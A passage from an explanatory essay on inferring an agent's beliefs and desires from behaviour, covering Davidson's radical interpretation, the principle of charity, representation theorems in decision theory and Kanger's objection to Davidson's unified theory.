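# Inferring an agent's values from its choices: the interpretation argument for desires and normative beliefs

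## What does it mean to read values from behaviour?

People learn what others want mostly by watching what they do and listening to what they say. Philosophers of mind and language ask whether this evidence is enough to determine what a person believes, desires and thinks is right, and what an observer has to assume about the person to interpret it. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) influentially argued that an observer can make sense of people only by assuming that they are largely rational and that their values, as well as their beliefs, are largely right. Some of his successors have used this view to argue that there are objective truths about what people have reason to do. Machine learning researchers have since faced a version of the same problem when writing algorithms that infer an agent's goals from its behaviour.

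### One act, many explanations

Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, gives the example of a cook who adds sage to a stew to improve its taste. He explains the act by two attitudes, her desire to improve the taste and her belief that adding sage will do it. The desire is a pro-attitude, his term for any attitude that favours something, such as wanting, preferring, valuing or approving. Davidson calls the pair a "primary reason" (*Donald Davidson*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The cook could have reasoned from this desire and belief to the conclusion that there was something to be said for adding sage, even if she didn't actually do so.

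Now suppose that a bystander does not know the cook's intention and sees only a hand, some grey-green leaves and a pot. Davidson's pair fits what he sees. So do these:

- The cook believes that sage will mask the taste of meat that is past its best, and wants her guests not to notice.
- She believes that her brother-in-law cannot stand sage, and wants him to go home early.
- She believes that sage wards off colds, and does not care how the stew tastes.

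Each pair makes the act as reasonable as the original pair does. It is easy to produce more, because the act results from a belief and a desire together. For almost any belief about what the leaves will do, some desire would combine with it to produce the same hand movement.

Davidson adds two cases that make the bystander's position worse. A cook might want a tastier stew and believe that sage would improve it, but put in the sage thinking it was parsley. Or she might put it in because somebody bumped her hand. In both cases she has the same desire and belief as in the first story, but they do not explain why she put in the sage. Davidson concludes that the attitudes must also cause the act, and cause it in the right way. He despaired of spelling out what the right way is. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, knows that loosening his grip would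 achieve this, and is so unnerved by this thought that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go on purpose.

An observer who has correctly identified an agent's intention still has to work out whether a desire or a normative belief lies behind it, since the intention can be the same either way. Davidson says, for example, that a man who nails boards together to build a squirrel house must either want to build one or think that he ought to.

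### Wanting and judging

The word "values" tends to blur the difference between desires and normative beliefs. A desire is an attitude of wanting something to be so. A normative belief is a belief about what there is reason to do, or about what is good, right or required.

Suppose two colleagues each light a cigarette. One wants it but judges that she should not have it, while the other sees nothing wrong with smoking. A passer-by can credit both with a desire to smoke, but he cannot tell from their behaviour that one of them thinks she is making a mistake. Abstaining is no more informative, because one person may turn down a cigarette because he judges that he should not smoke, and another because tobacco makes him feel sick.

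The smoker acts on purpose but against her own better judgement, which philosophers call weakness of will. Davidson's explanation is that the reason with the most causal force need not be the one the agent considers best. If he is right, people's actions are a better guide to how strong their desires are than to what they think they should do.

Desires and normative beliefs also differ in content. A desire can have the same content as an ordinary belief. *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity* gives the example of believing that one will get well and also wanting to. The content of a normative belief, however, is itself evaluative. In *Expressing Evaluations* (1984), Davidson contrasts wanting the sentence "Poverty is eradicated" to be true with accepting the sentence "It would be good if poverty were eradicated". He thinks it hard to see how these two attitudes could be entirely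 independent, but he does not treat them as identical. He also notes that judging an act good differs from judging that one ought to perform it.

On Davidson's account, someone who honestly says "It is desirable that I stop smoking" has some pro-attitude towards stopping. She feels some inclination to stop, and she will stop if she knows how, nothing stands in the way and she has no contrary values or desires. The smoker outside the office has a contrary desire, so her smoking is consistent with this account. Davidson is more guarded about inferring judgements from desires. A person who wants something sweet does not necessarily judge that it would be good to eat it. He suggests that she may hold only that eating it has some positive characteristic.

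The obvious way to find out the smoker's judgement is to ask her. When she says "I really shouldn't", we can learn her judgement only if we already know what "shouldn't" means and take her to be sincere.

### Starting without a dictionary

Davidson therefore asked how an observer could work out what an agent means, believes and wants without already knowing any of the three. This task is called radical interpretation. Davidson adapted the idea from his teacher, W. V. O. Quine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* retells Quine's thought experiment, in which a linguist is among people whose language nobody has ever translated. A rabbit runs past, one of them calls out "Gavagai!", and the linguist guesses that the word has to do with rabbits.

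The guess is sensible, but it assumes that the speaker recognised the rabbit as a rabbit. A speaker holds a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes. If he had taken the rabbit for a rat, "Gavagai!" might be his word for rats. Desires add a further unknown. Suppose the cook is also a stranger and says a single word as the sage goes in. It could be the name of the herb, a remark that the stew was bland, or a complaint about something unrelated. An observer could make a fair guess at the word's meaning if he knew what she believed and wanted, and knowing the meaning would help him work out her beliefs and desires, but at the outset he knows none of these.

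This difficulty stems from holism, the view that an attitude has its content only through its relations to many other attitudes. Davidson's *The Problem of Objectivity* points out that people want to make money because they believe it will get them things they need or value, and that a person who wants to go to the opera expects to enjoy the evening or thinks a friend would like her to come. Similarly, the cook could not want sage in particular if she had no beliefs about herbs, flavours or food. Nobody can attribute one attitude to her without attributing others. Anything counts as evidence about a desire only given some assumption about beliefs, and vice versa.

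Davidson enters the circle through the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter must find the agent largely consistent and largely right. The principle has two parts, coherence and correspondence. Coherence requires the interpreter to look for attitudes that are logically consistent and make sense of what the agent does. If a cook wants a better stew and adds sage to get one, the interpreter should not also conclude that she believes sage ruins stews, unless something else explains the inconsistency. Correspondence requires him to assume that she mostly believes what he would believe in her place. If she is standing in front of a pot in good light, he should assume she believes there is a pot there.

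The name "charity" is a little misleading, since the principle has nothing to do with kindness. It also allows the interpreter to find mistakes. If the sage and the parsley stand in identical jars, it is more reasonable to suppose that the cook mixed them up than that she has strange views about parsley. But she can make that mistake only if she is right about much else, such as what parsley is, that cooks put it in stews and that jars hold herbs. An observer who credited her with none of this knowledge would have no grounds for saying that her mistake was about parsley.

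This is why Davidson calls charity "the only policy available if we want to understand other people". He extends it to desires and evaluations, holding that an interpreter must match the other person's values with his own in enough matters for their differences to make sense. That extension is much more contentious than the assumption about the pot, and the argument from charity to true values depends on it.

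### What is there to find?

Suppose an observer with every recording she could ask for settles on an account of what the cook wants. We can ask whether her evidence was good enough, which is a question about how an observer could find out what an agent values. We can also ask what makes it the case that the cook has these desires at all, and whether the best possible account of the cook could still be false. This second question is about constitution, and it is the one the philosopher David Lewis, who also wrote about radical interpretation, said he was asking about his imaginary subject, Karl. In a line that Byrne quotes in *Interpretivism*, Lewis asks "how do the facts determine these facts?", rather than how anyone could discover Karl's beliefs and desires.

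Interpretationists hold that an agent has whatever attitudes the best interpretation of the agent would assign to it. Byrne calls this view interpretivism and formulates it for beliefs as the thesis that a person believes something if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would be disposed to attribute that belief to her. The same goes for desires. The interpreter's information cannot include a list of the person's attitudes, because that would make the thesis trivially true. Byrne finds the view in Davidson and Daniel Dennett. For Dennett, to be a believer is just to be a system whose behaviour others can reliably predict by treating it as having beliefs and desires.

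The main attraction of the view is that it ties the mind to the physical world without defining mental terms in physical ones. An ideal interpreter would interpret two people differently only if they or their surroundings differed physically. If her interpretations capture the facts about their attitudes, then their attitudes cannot differ without such a physical difference. The view does not need to define "wants a better stew" in terms of neurons, because it appeals to an interpreter who has beliefs and desires of her own. Byrne points out that this appeal also limits what the thesis can explain. An account that assumes an interpreter with beliefs cannot explain what having a belief consists in. At most, it guarantees that the interpreter's verdicts always match the facts.

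A standard objection is that something could behave exactly as a person does without having any beliefs or desires. Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body without a brain, run by a computer on Mars. The computer holds a vast but finite list of what a typical human would do given any past history and present stimulation, so the body behaves exactly as a person would. Peacocke concludes that it believes and wants nothing. An interpretationist can reply by telling the interpreter about the computer, but then behaviour alone no longer settles what an agent wants. Byrne doubts Peacocke's conclusion. He suggests that if we shrank the computer to the size of a brain and put it in the skull, our considered opinion of the body's mental life ought not to change. If he is right, much of the example's persuasiveness comes from placing the computer on Mars.

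If charity is only a sound method of inquiry, an agent could still have thoroughly mistaken values, and a charitable interpreter would misread her. To conclude that agents' values must be largely right, we need a reason to think that charity governs what it is to have attitudes, not only how outsiders guess at them.

### Too little data, and data that never decide

The bystander at the stove has too little evidence, but he could get more by watching whether the cook tastes the stew afterwards, or whether she still reaches for the sage when her brother-in-law is away. This problem is called underdetermination. The evidence he has fits several accounts, though further evidence might eliminate all but one.

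Interpretation is indeterminate when all possible evidence fits more than one account. Holism makes this possible, since an interpreter can change his account of one sentence or attitude and compensate elsewhere. If the cook tastes the stew, winces and says "Lovely", she may use the word for any strong flavour, or she may mean what everyone means by it and be deceiving herself about the taste. More conversation will often decide between such readings, but Davidson thinks it need not. He writes that when an interpreter has to choose between an odd meaning, confused reasoning and an egregious error of fact, "there is not necessarily just one correct theory".

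Philosophers disagree about what follows when rival interpretations fit the same behaviour. Quine concluded that there is no fact of the matter about what speakers mean. Davidson thought the rival accounts describe a single structure in different terms, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the choice between them to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. The economist John Harsanyi, whom Davidson discusses in connection with comparing different people's preferences, argued that if two people behave alike in every relevant observable respect, a hidden difference between them is "a completely gratuitous hypothesis". His argument appeals to good scientific method and does not quite settle whether behaviour constitutes preferences, because one can agree that nobody should believe in the hidden difference and still think that there might be one.

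The temperature comparison is reassuring where rival accounts differ only as temperature scales do, for instance in the numbers that decision theorists assign to the strength of desires from choices. It is less reassuring if the cook is considerate on one account and spiteful on another that adjusts her beliefs to match, because no formula converts consideration into spite. Whether charity rules out one of those accounts depends on whether the interpreter may assume from the start that she has decent values.

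Davidson thought that he must assume something of the kind, writing that creatures with thoughts "necessarily share their leading values with us". Robert Myers goes further in a book with Claudine Verheggen, which Sultanescu (2020) introduces in *Book Symposium*. He argues that people's normative attitudes get their content in the first instance from interaction with one another and with normative features of the world they share. The resulting argument about values starts from the claim that an interpreter can attribute desires and normative beliefs to an agent only by finding that agent largely coherent and largely right, about what matters as well as about what is the case. The argument treats this as a condition on having such attitudes at all, not just a rule of thumb for interpreters, so anyone who values anything must be largely right about what there is reason to value. The conclusion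 is that there must be truths about reasons that do not depend on what any one agent thinks.

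## What do the choices of a rational agent reveal?

Charity requires an interpreter to find an agent both coherent and largely right, and coherence is the easier of the two to make precise. Decision theorists describe a perfectly coherent agent as someone who has degrees of belief, from 0 (certain that something is false) to 1 (certain that it is true), and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how much she wants an outcome. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by how likely she thinks that outcome is. Her choices therefore depend on beliefs and desires together, as the cook's did, and an observer who sees only one choice could explain it by many different combinations of the two. In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out a way to infer both from choices.

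### Ramsey's method

Ramsey begins with bets on something the agent does not care about. He calls a proposition "ethically neutral" if its truth or falsity makes no difference to how much she values any outcome. (The term has little to do with ethics.) Suppose the cook does not mind how a coin lands. An observer has two prizes, a weekend by the sea and a tea towel, and knows only that she would rather have the weekend. He lets her choose between two bets:

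- the weekend if the coin lands heads, the tea towel if it lands tails
- the tea towel if it lands heads, the weekend if it lands tails

If she thought heads more likely, she would take the first bet, and if she thought tails more likely, she would take the second. If she is indifferent, she must believe to degree one half that the coin will land heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* give the algebra. Writing h for her degree of belief in heads, indifference means that

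h·u(weekend) + (1 − h)·u(towel) = h·u(towel) + (1 − h)·u(weekend).

Since the two utilities differ, the equation holds only if h = 1/2. The observer has now measured one of her beliefs without knowing how strongly she wants either prize.

The observer can use the coin to compare differences in utility. Suppose she is also indifferent between the first bet and a restaurant dinner for certain. She gives heads and tails equal weight, so the dinner's utility must be halfway between those of the towel and the weekend. If he sets the towel at 0 and the weekend at 100, the dinner is at 50. He finds in the same way that a kitchen knife is halfway between the dinner and the weekend, at 75, and that a cookbook is halfway between the towel and the dinner, at 25.

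The numbers 0 and 100 are arbitrary, like the zero and the size of a degree on a thermometer. The observer can conclude that she prefers the dinner to the towel by as much as she prefers the weekend to the dinner, but not that she wants the weekend twice as much as the dinner.

With this scale he can measure her other beliefs. Suppose she is indifferent between A for certain and a bet that pays B if p is true and C if it is false. Then u(A) = P(p)·u(B) + (1 − P(p))·u(C), and rearranging gives

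P(p) = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C)).

Suppose the observer wants to know how sure the agent is that the jar on her shelf holds sage and not parsley. He finds that she is indifferent between the knife for certain and a bet that pays the weekend if the jar holds sage and the cookbook if it doesn't. Her degree of belief in sage is then (75 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 2/3. He can check this with other prizes. If she maximises expected utility, she should also be indifferent between the dinner for certain and a bet that pays the knife if the jar holds sage and the towel if it doesn't, because (50 − 0) / (75 − 0) is also 2/3. The choice of scale makes no difference. If we convert the utilities as though from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the first calculation becomes (167 − 77) / (212 − 77), which is still 2/3.

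The method requires ethically neutral propositions, and many philosophers have doubted that there are enough of them, since a superstitious cook might care how the coin lands. The observer also has to explain the bets to the agent. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson report in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that Davidson thought this ruled the method out for radical interpretation, because the interpreter would have to know the agent's language before starting. Davidson's alternative uses preferences among sentences that the interpreter does not yet understand.

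### What the theorems guarantee

Ramsey also sketched a representation theorem, a proof that preferences meeting certain conditions can be described by a probability function and a utility function. The statistician Leonard Savage published the best-known such theorem in 1954. He distinguishes states of the world (the jar holds sage, the jar holds parsley) from consequences (a good stew, a bad one), and treats an act as a rule that assigns a consequence to each state. One of his conditions is transitivity, which requires that someone who prefers a first act to a second and the second to a third also prefer the first to the third. Another is that her preference between two acts must not depend on states in which both have the same consequence. If she meets all of Savage's conditions, exactly one probability function represents her beliefs, and her utilities are fixed apart from the choice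 of zero and unit.

To get this result, Savage must assume that the agent has preferences among a very large number of acts. For every consequence, there must be an act that produces it in every state. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson ask us to imagine someone who thinks that a meteorite might soon kill all of humanity. She would need a preference about an act that has the same consequence whether the meteorite strikes or humanity lasts another 200,000 years. It is hard to see how anyone could perform such an act, or believe that she could. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, is less troubled, pointing out that the acts need only be possible, not available to her now, and that the assumption is plausible for an agent who cares about only two or three things. Most people care about many more, so the assumption remains a problem in their case.

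Richard Jeffrey's theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem, does not use these acts. In Jeffrey's theory, people believe and desire the same things, which are propositions. We can think of an agent who prefers one proposition to another as someone who would rather learn that the first is true. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, given that the proposition is true. Davidson and Lewis both relied on this theory when they wrote about interpretation.

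The drawback is that the agent's preferences no longer determine her beliefs. Suppose the cook enters a stew competition with three possible results. Here are two accounts of her attitudes, in which news that tells her nothing has a utility of zero.

| Result | Belief (first account) | Utility (first account) | Belief (second account) | Utility (second account) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wins | 0.30 | 2 | 0.45 | 4/3 |
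| Nobody notices her stew | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| The judges fall ill | 0.30 | −2 | 0.15 | −4 |

On the first account, she thinks she is as likely to poison the judges as to win, and she dreads poisoning them as much as she hopes to win. On the second, she thinks poisoning them is only a third as likely as winning, but she dreads it three times as much as she hopes to win. In each row, belief multiplied by utility is the same on both accounts, so she ranks every piece of news about the competition in the same order on both. For example, on both accounts she prefers the news that she will win to the news that she will either win or go unnoticed, and she prefers that to the news that she will go unnoticed. But on the first account she thinks she will most likely go unnoticed, and on the second she thinks she will most likely win.

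We can produce such rivals by multiplying each probability by 1 + c·u, where u is the proposition's utility and c is a fixed number (1/4 in this example), and dividing each utility by the same factor. The factor has to stay positive, or some probabilities would be zero or negative. If the cook's utilities had no upper or lower limit, only c = 0 would keep the factor positive, and her preferences would fix her beliefs after all. But it would be odd if having beliefs required having desires without limit.

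The competition supports Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's main point, that perfectly coherent preferences can leave an agent's expectations open. But they go too far in claiming that preferences of Jeffrey's kind do not settle which of almost any two propositions she thinks is more likely, as long as she considers neither almost impossible and is not nearly neutral about either. If she finds two propositions equally desirable, the recipe multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so their order stays the same. One of their examples compares "It will snow in London and I will have a successful career" with the same sentence about Copenhagen, and these are equally desirable to anyone who does not care where it snows.

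Davidson's comparison of rival interpretations to temperature scales is hard to apply here. Rawling notes that all scales of length agree about which of two objects is longer. The two accounts of the cook agree about the order of her preferences but not about the order of her beliefs, so they are not two scales for measuring the same beliefs.

Decision theorists have found ways to restore uniqueness within Jeffrey's theory. James Joyce adds facts about which of two propositions the agent is more confident in, and Richard Bradley adds preferences among conditionals. For example, an agent might prefer learning "if dinner is chicken, there will be white wine" to learning "if dinner is beef, there will be beer". Neither addition helps an observer who has only the agent's behaviour as evidence. Joyce's facts about confidence are part of what the observer was trying to find out. We can offer the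 agent a choice between chicken with white wine and beef with beer, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that neither this choice nor any other we could offer would show which of Bradley's conditionals she prefers.

### When a prize is worth more in some states than in others

Savage's theorem does yield a single probability function, but it assumes that a consequence is worth the same in every state. Suppose the cook works in a restaurant that may close, and she bets on whether it will. Her bets could fit either of two accounts of her attitudes. On the first, she thinks closure and survival equally likely, and money is worth twice as much to her if she is out of work. On the second, she thinks closure twice as likely as survival, and money is worth the same to her either way. If x is the sum she wins, the first account gives closure and survival probabilities (1/2, 1/2) and utilities (2x,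 x), while the second gives them probabilities (2/3, 1/3) and utilities (x, x).

She is now offered a choice between a bet that pays £30 if the restaurant closes and one that pays £50 if it survives. The bets have expected utilities of 30 and 25 on the first account, and 20 and about 16.7 on the second, so on either account she bets on closure. If the prize for survival rises to £60, she is indifferent on both accounts. Further bets would not distinguish the accounts, because the expected utility of any bet on the second is two thirds of what it is on the first.

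An observer who follows Savage will choose the second account and conclude that the cook is pessimistic about the restaurant. But it may just be that she would need the money more if she lost her job. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, note that the standard theorems cannot correctly represent agents whose utilities depend on the state, and that we are arguably such agents. Measuring her belief about the jar depended on a similar assumption, that she would enjoy a weekend by the sea just as much whichever herb she owned. That assumption is safe, but it is about what she values and does not come from her bets.

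The cook would choose differently under the two accounts if a coin toss decided whether the restaurant closed. Suppose it will close on heads and stay open on tails, and she can have either £30 on heads or £50 on tails. On the first account, the £30 option has an expected utility of 30 and the £50 option 25, so she takes the £30. On the second, the expected utilities are 15 and 25, so she takes the £50. But an observer can rarely make a restaurant's closure depend on a coin toss. He could ask her to imagine the choice, but he would then be relying on what she said she would do.

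### Preferences as choices

Some economists avoid these problems by making a weaker claim. On the revealed-preference view, to prefer one thing to another is just to be disposed to choose it when both are on offer. Probabilities and utilities are then a convenient way to summarise choices, and the claim is only that people choose as if they had them. This makes sense if the aim is to predict behaviour, but Dekel and Lipman (2010), in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, hold that economic theory of this kind should provide understanding as well as predictions. We can predict how the cook will bet on her restaurant without choosing between the two accounts, but to understand why she bets that way, we need to know whether she is pessimistic about the restaurant or worried about money.

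The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices depend on what people believe their options to be. His example is Romeo, who chooses death when he thinks Juliet is dead. His choice doesn't show that he prefers death to a life with her, because he doesn't know he could have that life. An economist can say that the choice reveals Romeo's preference between the options as he sees them, but this relies on his beliefs, which the revealed-preference view was meant to avoid.

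Elliott describes further gaps between choice and preference. If the cook takes the knife and leaves the dinner, she may prefer the knife, or she may have been indifferent and had to take something. Her choice also shows only which option she ranked highest at the time. To learn how she ranks the rest, an observer has to know what she would choose if her favourite were unavailable. Elliott regards these as problems of method. His main objection is that the view is false. It conflicts with any plausible account of how people revise their beliefs, so what people would choose from other sets of options need not match their actual preferences. For example, a cook who found only sage and turnips in her cupboard would wonder what had happened to everything else, and her answer might affect what she decided to cook.

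The economist Amartya Sen raises a different difficulty, about how to describe the options. A guest at a dinner party declines an apple when it is the last one in the bowl, but takes one when there are two. If the options are "an apple" and "no apple", he seems to prefer each to the other. The obvious explanation is that he likes apples and thinks it rude to take the last one. Sen concludes that we cannot tell from choices alone whether they are consistent. We also need to know something about the chooser's aims or values.

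We could remove the inconsistency by treating "taking the last apple" as a separate option from "taking an apple". John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), applies the same approach to circular preferences. His character Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. These preferences violate transitivity. Maurice can reply that staying at home when he could have gone to Rome is a different option from staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering, so his preferences are not circular after all.

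If anyone may divide up options in this way, nobody violates transitivity, and the condition doesn't limit what an interpreter may attribute. Broome avoids this by treating two options as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might be such a difference, while the day of the week on which Maurice stays at home probably isn't. The interpreter therefore needs a view about what it is reasonable to care about before he can say whether Maurice is coherent. So the coherence half of charity seems to depend on a judgement about values, which we might have expected only in the other half.

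### Does a description that fits describe the mind?

Even if a single probability function and a single utility scale fit everything the cook would choose, we might still ask whether they are her beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg remark that one can represent a cash machine as a bank teller with a tireless work ethic, even though it isn't one. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise finds nothing in the theorems to indicate that a probability function built from someone's preferences must match her degrees of belief.

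The philosopher Lyle Zynda made the problem more precise in 2000 by constructing a rival description. He multiplied each probability from the theorem by nine and added one, so that degrees of belief run from 1 to 10. These break the laws of probability. The cook's degrees of belief in heads and in tails are now 5.5 each, which add up to 11, although certainty is only 10. But if she weighs up an option by multiplying each utility by her degree of belief minus one, she makes exactly the choices she would make if she had ordinary probabilities and maximised expected utility. We therefore cannot tell from her choices alone which description is true of her. It is natural to prefer the ordinary one because it is simpler, but simplicity is a reason for choosing a theory, not something we observe in her behaviour.

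Meacham and Weisberg give a more dramatic case, in which Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, but he still prefers, and chooses, what will keep her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem still assigns him the same probabilities and utilities, which no longer match his beliefs and desires.

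An interpretationist can deny that the story makes sense. If having certain beliefs and desires consists in being disposed to make the choices they would lead to, then someone who always protects Adler does not have Moriarty's desires. Lewis, who held a view of this kind, thought that decision theory sets out systematically what we already assume about how beliefs and desires lead people to act. Meacham and Weisberg anticipate this reply. They answer that it requires adding something to the theorem, since the theorem does not link its two functions to anyone's state of mind, and they argue that nobody has a good way to supply the link.

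If the link is a claim about human psychology, it conflicts with evidence that people do not maximise expected utility. Many people would drive across town to pay $40 for groceries instead of $50, but not to pay $2,285 for a computer instead of $2,295, although both trips save $10. Psychologists have found many such patterns, including reversals of preference that violate transitivity, and have models that predict people's choices better than expected utility does. If the link is a matter of definition, so that "belief" and "utility" mean whatever the theorem assigns, the definition does not apply to people whose preferences violate the theorem's conditions, which includes nearly everyone. Ramsey himself seems to have had second thoughts about the psychological reading. *Probability and Partial Belief*, a postscript he wrote in 1929, treats the laws of probability as a condition of consistency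 on the theory that people maximise expected utility.

This argument is strong against the claim that the theorems by themselves define belief and desire. It is weaker against Davidson, who never proposed to interpret people by their choices alone, and whose principle of charity requires only that they be largely coherent. But an interpreter who allows for lapses has to decide which choices to treat as lapses. The shopper who won't drive across town for the computer may be bad at comparing sums of money, or she may enjoy a large percentage discount. If we attribute enough such tastes to people, we could make any choice look rational. Meacham and Weisberg object that on this approach "utility is just the residue of preference once belief is factored out". An interpreter who calculates the shopper's utilities this way counts her habits and mistakes among her desires, so he has not found out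 what she wants.

Weakness of will poses a similar problem for an interpreter who wants to know what an agent judges to be right. A smoker may think she should not have a cigarette and light one anyway. A theorem that treats her choices as preferences will assign smoking a higher utility than abstaining. If utility measures the strength of her desires, this may be correct, but the description omits her judgement that she should not smoke. If utility measures how good she thinks each option is, the description gets her judgement backwards. Jeffrey suggested that someone like her prefers smoking but also prefers not to have that preference. Meacham and Weisberg reply that she would then be doing the best she can by her own lights, and we could not criticise her for smoking. Besides, wishing to be rid of a desire is different from judging that one ought not to act on it. She might wish she did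 not want cigarettes only because the craving keeps her awake.

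## Can meanings, beliefs and desires be worked out together?

Decision theorists usually find out what people prefer by describing options to them. To measure how sure the cook is that her jar holds sage, an observer has to ask something like "Would you rather have the knife, or the weekend if the jar holds sage and the cookbook if it doesn't?" If she calls parsley "sage", her answer will show how sure she is that the jar holds parsley, and the observer will credit her with a belief she does not have. Davidson concluded that people in such experiments are in effect choosing between sentences, while the experimenter assumes he knows what the sentences mean to them, which a radical interpreter cannot assume.

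The interpreter also cannot translate the speaker's language first and measure her attitudes afterwards, because he needs to know something about her beliefs before he can translate. Davidson originally thought that an interpreter could start from the sentences a speaker holds true and use charity to separate meaning from belief. He later decided that the interpreter must also know how confident she is of each sentence. If she becomes more confident of one sentence whenever she becomes more confident of another, this would make sense if the second meant that there is a patter on the roof and the first that it is raining. But decision theorists measure confidence by offering bets, which already requires translating the bets into her language.

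Davidson responded by proposing a "unified theory" that would yield meanings, beliefs and desires together. He published it in 1980, and a revised version appears in *Problems of Rationality* (2004).

### Preferring a sentence true

In this theory, the interpreter's evidence is which of two sentences the agent would rather have true. Suppose again that the cook is a stranger, and that two of her sentences are "Lomi" and "Tavo". The interpreter could know that she would rather have "Lomi" true than "Tavo" without knowing what either means, much as we can tell which team a stranger wants to win without knowing what game the teams are playing. Her preference depends on what the sentences mean to her, how much she wants various things to happen, and how likely she thinks they are. Davidson hoped to recover all three from the pattern of such preferences.

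Davidson says little about how the interpreter would discover these attitudes. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson ask how he can tell, when a speaker picks one of two sentences, whether she wants it to be true or already believes that it is. Davidson would let him guess and test the result. If he guesses the wrong attitude, "the theory will yield nothing intelligible".

Jeffrey's decision theory suits this evidence because it needs no bets. It applies to anything that people can combine with "and", "or" and "not", so Davidson replaces Jeffrey's propositions with sentences. The central rule concerns sentences s and t that cannot both be true:

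des(s or t) = (P(s)·des(s) + P(t)·des(t)) / (P(s) + P(t)).

Here P is the agent's degree of belief and des is desirability, or how much she wants the sentence to be true. Suppose a guest will bring wine, flowers or nothing. The cook values wine at 10 and flowers at 4, and she thinks flowers are twice as likely as wine. The desirability of "He will bring wine or flowers" is then (1·10 + 2·4)/3, or 6. This is closer to the value of flowers because she thinks they are more likely.

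### From preferences to meanings

To use the rule, the interpreter has to know which of her words mean "or" and "not". Davidson first looks for a word that means "not both" (logicians call this the Sheffer stroke), because the interpreter can define "and", "or" and "not" in terms of it. For example, "not both s and s" means "not s".

Under the averaging rule, the weighted average of the desirabilities of s and "not s" is the desirability of "s or not s", a logical truth like "Either it will rain or it won't". Jeffrey sets this at 0, since nobody has any reason to hope for or dread what is bound to be true. So s and "not s" cannot both be good news, with desirabilities above 0, or both be bad news, with desirabilities below it.

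Suppose the cook has a word "zek" that joins two sentences. If it means "not both", then "Lomi zek Lomi" means "not Lomi", and "Tavo zek (Tavo zek Tavo)" is a logical truth, because it denies that "Tavo" and its negation are both true. The interpreter therefore checks the cook's preferences among these compounds and others like them. The cook should not rank a sentence and its supposed negation both above the supposed logical truth, or both below it. If "zek" meant "and", "Lomi zek Lomi" would mean "Lomi" and the supposed logical truth would mean "Tavo", so the cook would fail this test whenever she preferred "Lomi" to "Tavo". Davidson adds that the supposed negations must not all be equally desirable. This rules out "if", which would otherwise pass the test because "if Lomi, then Lomi" is true whatever "Lomi" means.

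Now that the interpreter can recognise negation, he can compare her degrees of belief. Suppose the cook finds "Lomi" and "Tavo" equally desirable, and better than a logical truth, but would rather have "Lomi" false than "Tavo" false. She must then be more confident that "Tavo" is true. She would be equally glad to learn that either was true, but more disappointed to learn that "Tavo" was false because she had more strongly expected it to be true.

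With enough comparisons the interpreter can assign numbers. Suppose he puts both sentences at 2, "not Lomi" at −1 and "not Tavo" at −4. Since the average for each sentence and its negation must be 0, we have

P(s) = −des(not s) / (des(s) − des(not s)).

Her degree of belief in "Lomi" is 1/(2 + 1), or 1/3, and in "Tavo" it is 4/(2 + 4), or 2/3.

He still does not know what either sentence means. Davidson has him find out by looking at what changes her degrees of belief. If she becomes almost certain of "Tavo" whenever someone is at her door, and almost certain of its negation when no one is, he can hypothesize that "Tavo" is true if and only if there is a visitor at the door. If her confidence in "Lomi" rises as the stew thickens, perhaps it means that the stew is ready. He can now say that the cook, who has just heard footsteps outside, is two thirds sure that she has a visitor, and wants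 one as much as she wants the stew to be ready.

In these last steps the interpreter relies on charity, expecting her to agree with him more often about what anyone can plainly see than about what is hidden or inferred. To interpret words further from observation, he looks at which sentences she treats as evidence for which others, as with the patter and the rain. Davidson wanted to show that it is possible in principle to attribute meanings, beliefs and desires to someone without taking any of them for granted. He did not think people really learn to understand each other this way.

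### Kanger's objection

Davidson needed three attempts to find a logical word that he could identify from a person's preferences. In 1978 he looked for "neither … nor", using the principle that someone prefers s to t exactly when she prefers "not t" to "not s". The cook is a counterexample, because she would rather have "Lomi" false than "Tavo" false but doesn't prefer "Tavo" to "Lomi".

Davidson presented a second attempt in Oslo in 1979. He proposed to start with the connective "exactly one of", assuming that "exactly one of s and t" is never better than both s and t or worse than both. The Swedish logician Stig Kanger, whom he met there, showed him that this is false of people who maximise expected utility. *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation* (Rabinowicz 2002) describes their exchange.

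Rabinowicz gives a numerical example, adapted here to dessert. The cook thinks it equally likely that her guest will bring nothing, a tart or a cake, which she values at 0, 2 and 3 respectively. "He will bring nothing or a tart" therefore has a desirability of 1, and "He will bring nothing or a cake" has a desirability of 1.5. Both sentences are true if he brings nothing, so "Exactly one of these sentences is true" excludes the worst case. It is true only if he brings a tart or a cake, so its desirability is 2.5, higher than that of either sentence.

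Kanger made a paradox out of this in a two-page note published in 1980. He presented two conditions that he said "seem evident":

- If A is better than B, "exactly one of A and B" is no better than A and no worse than B.
- For some A and B, the four sentences A, B, "not A" and "not B" all differ in value.

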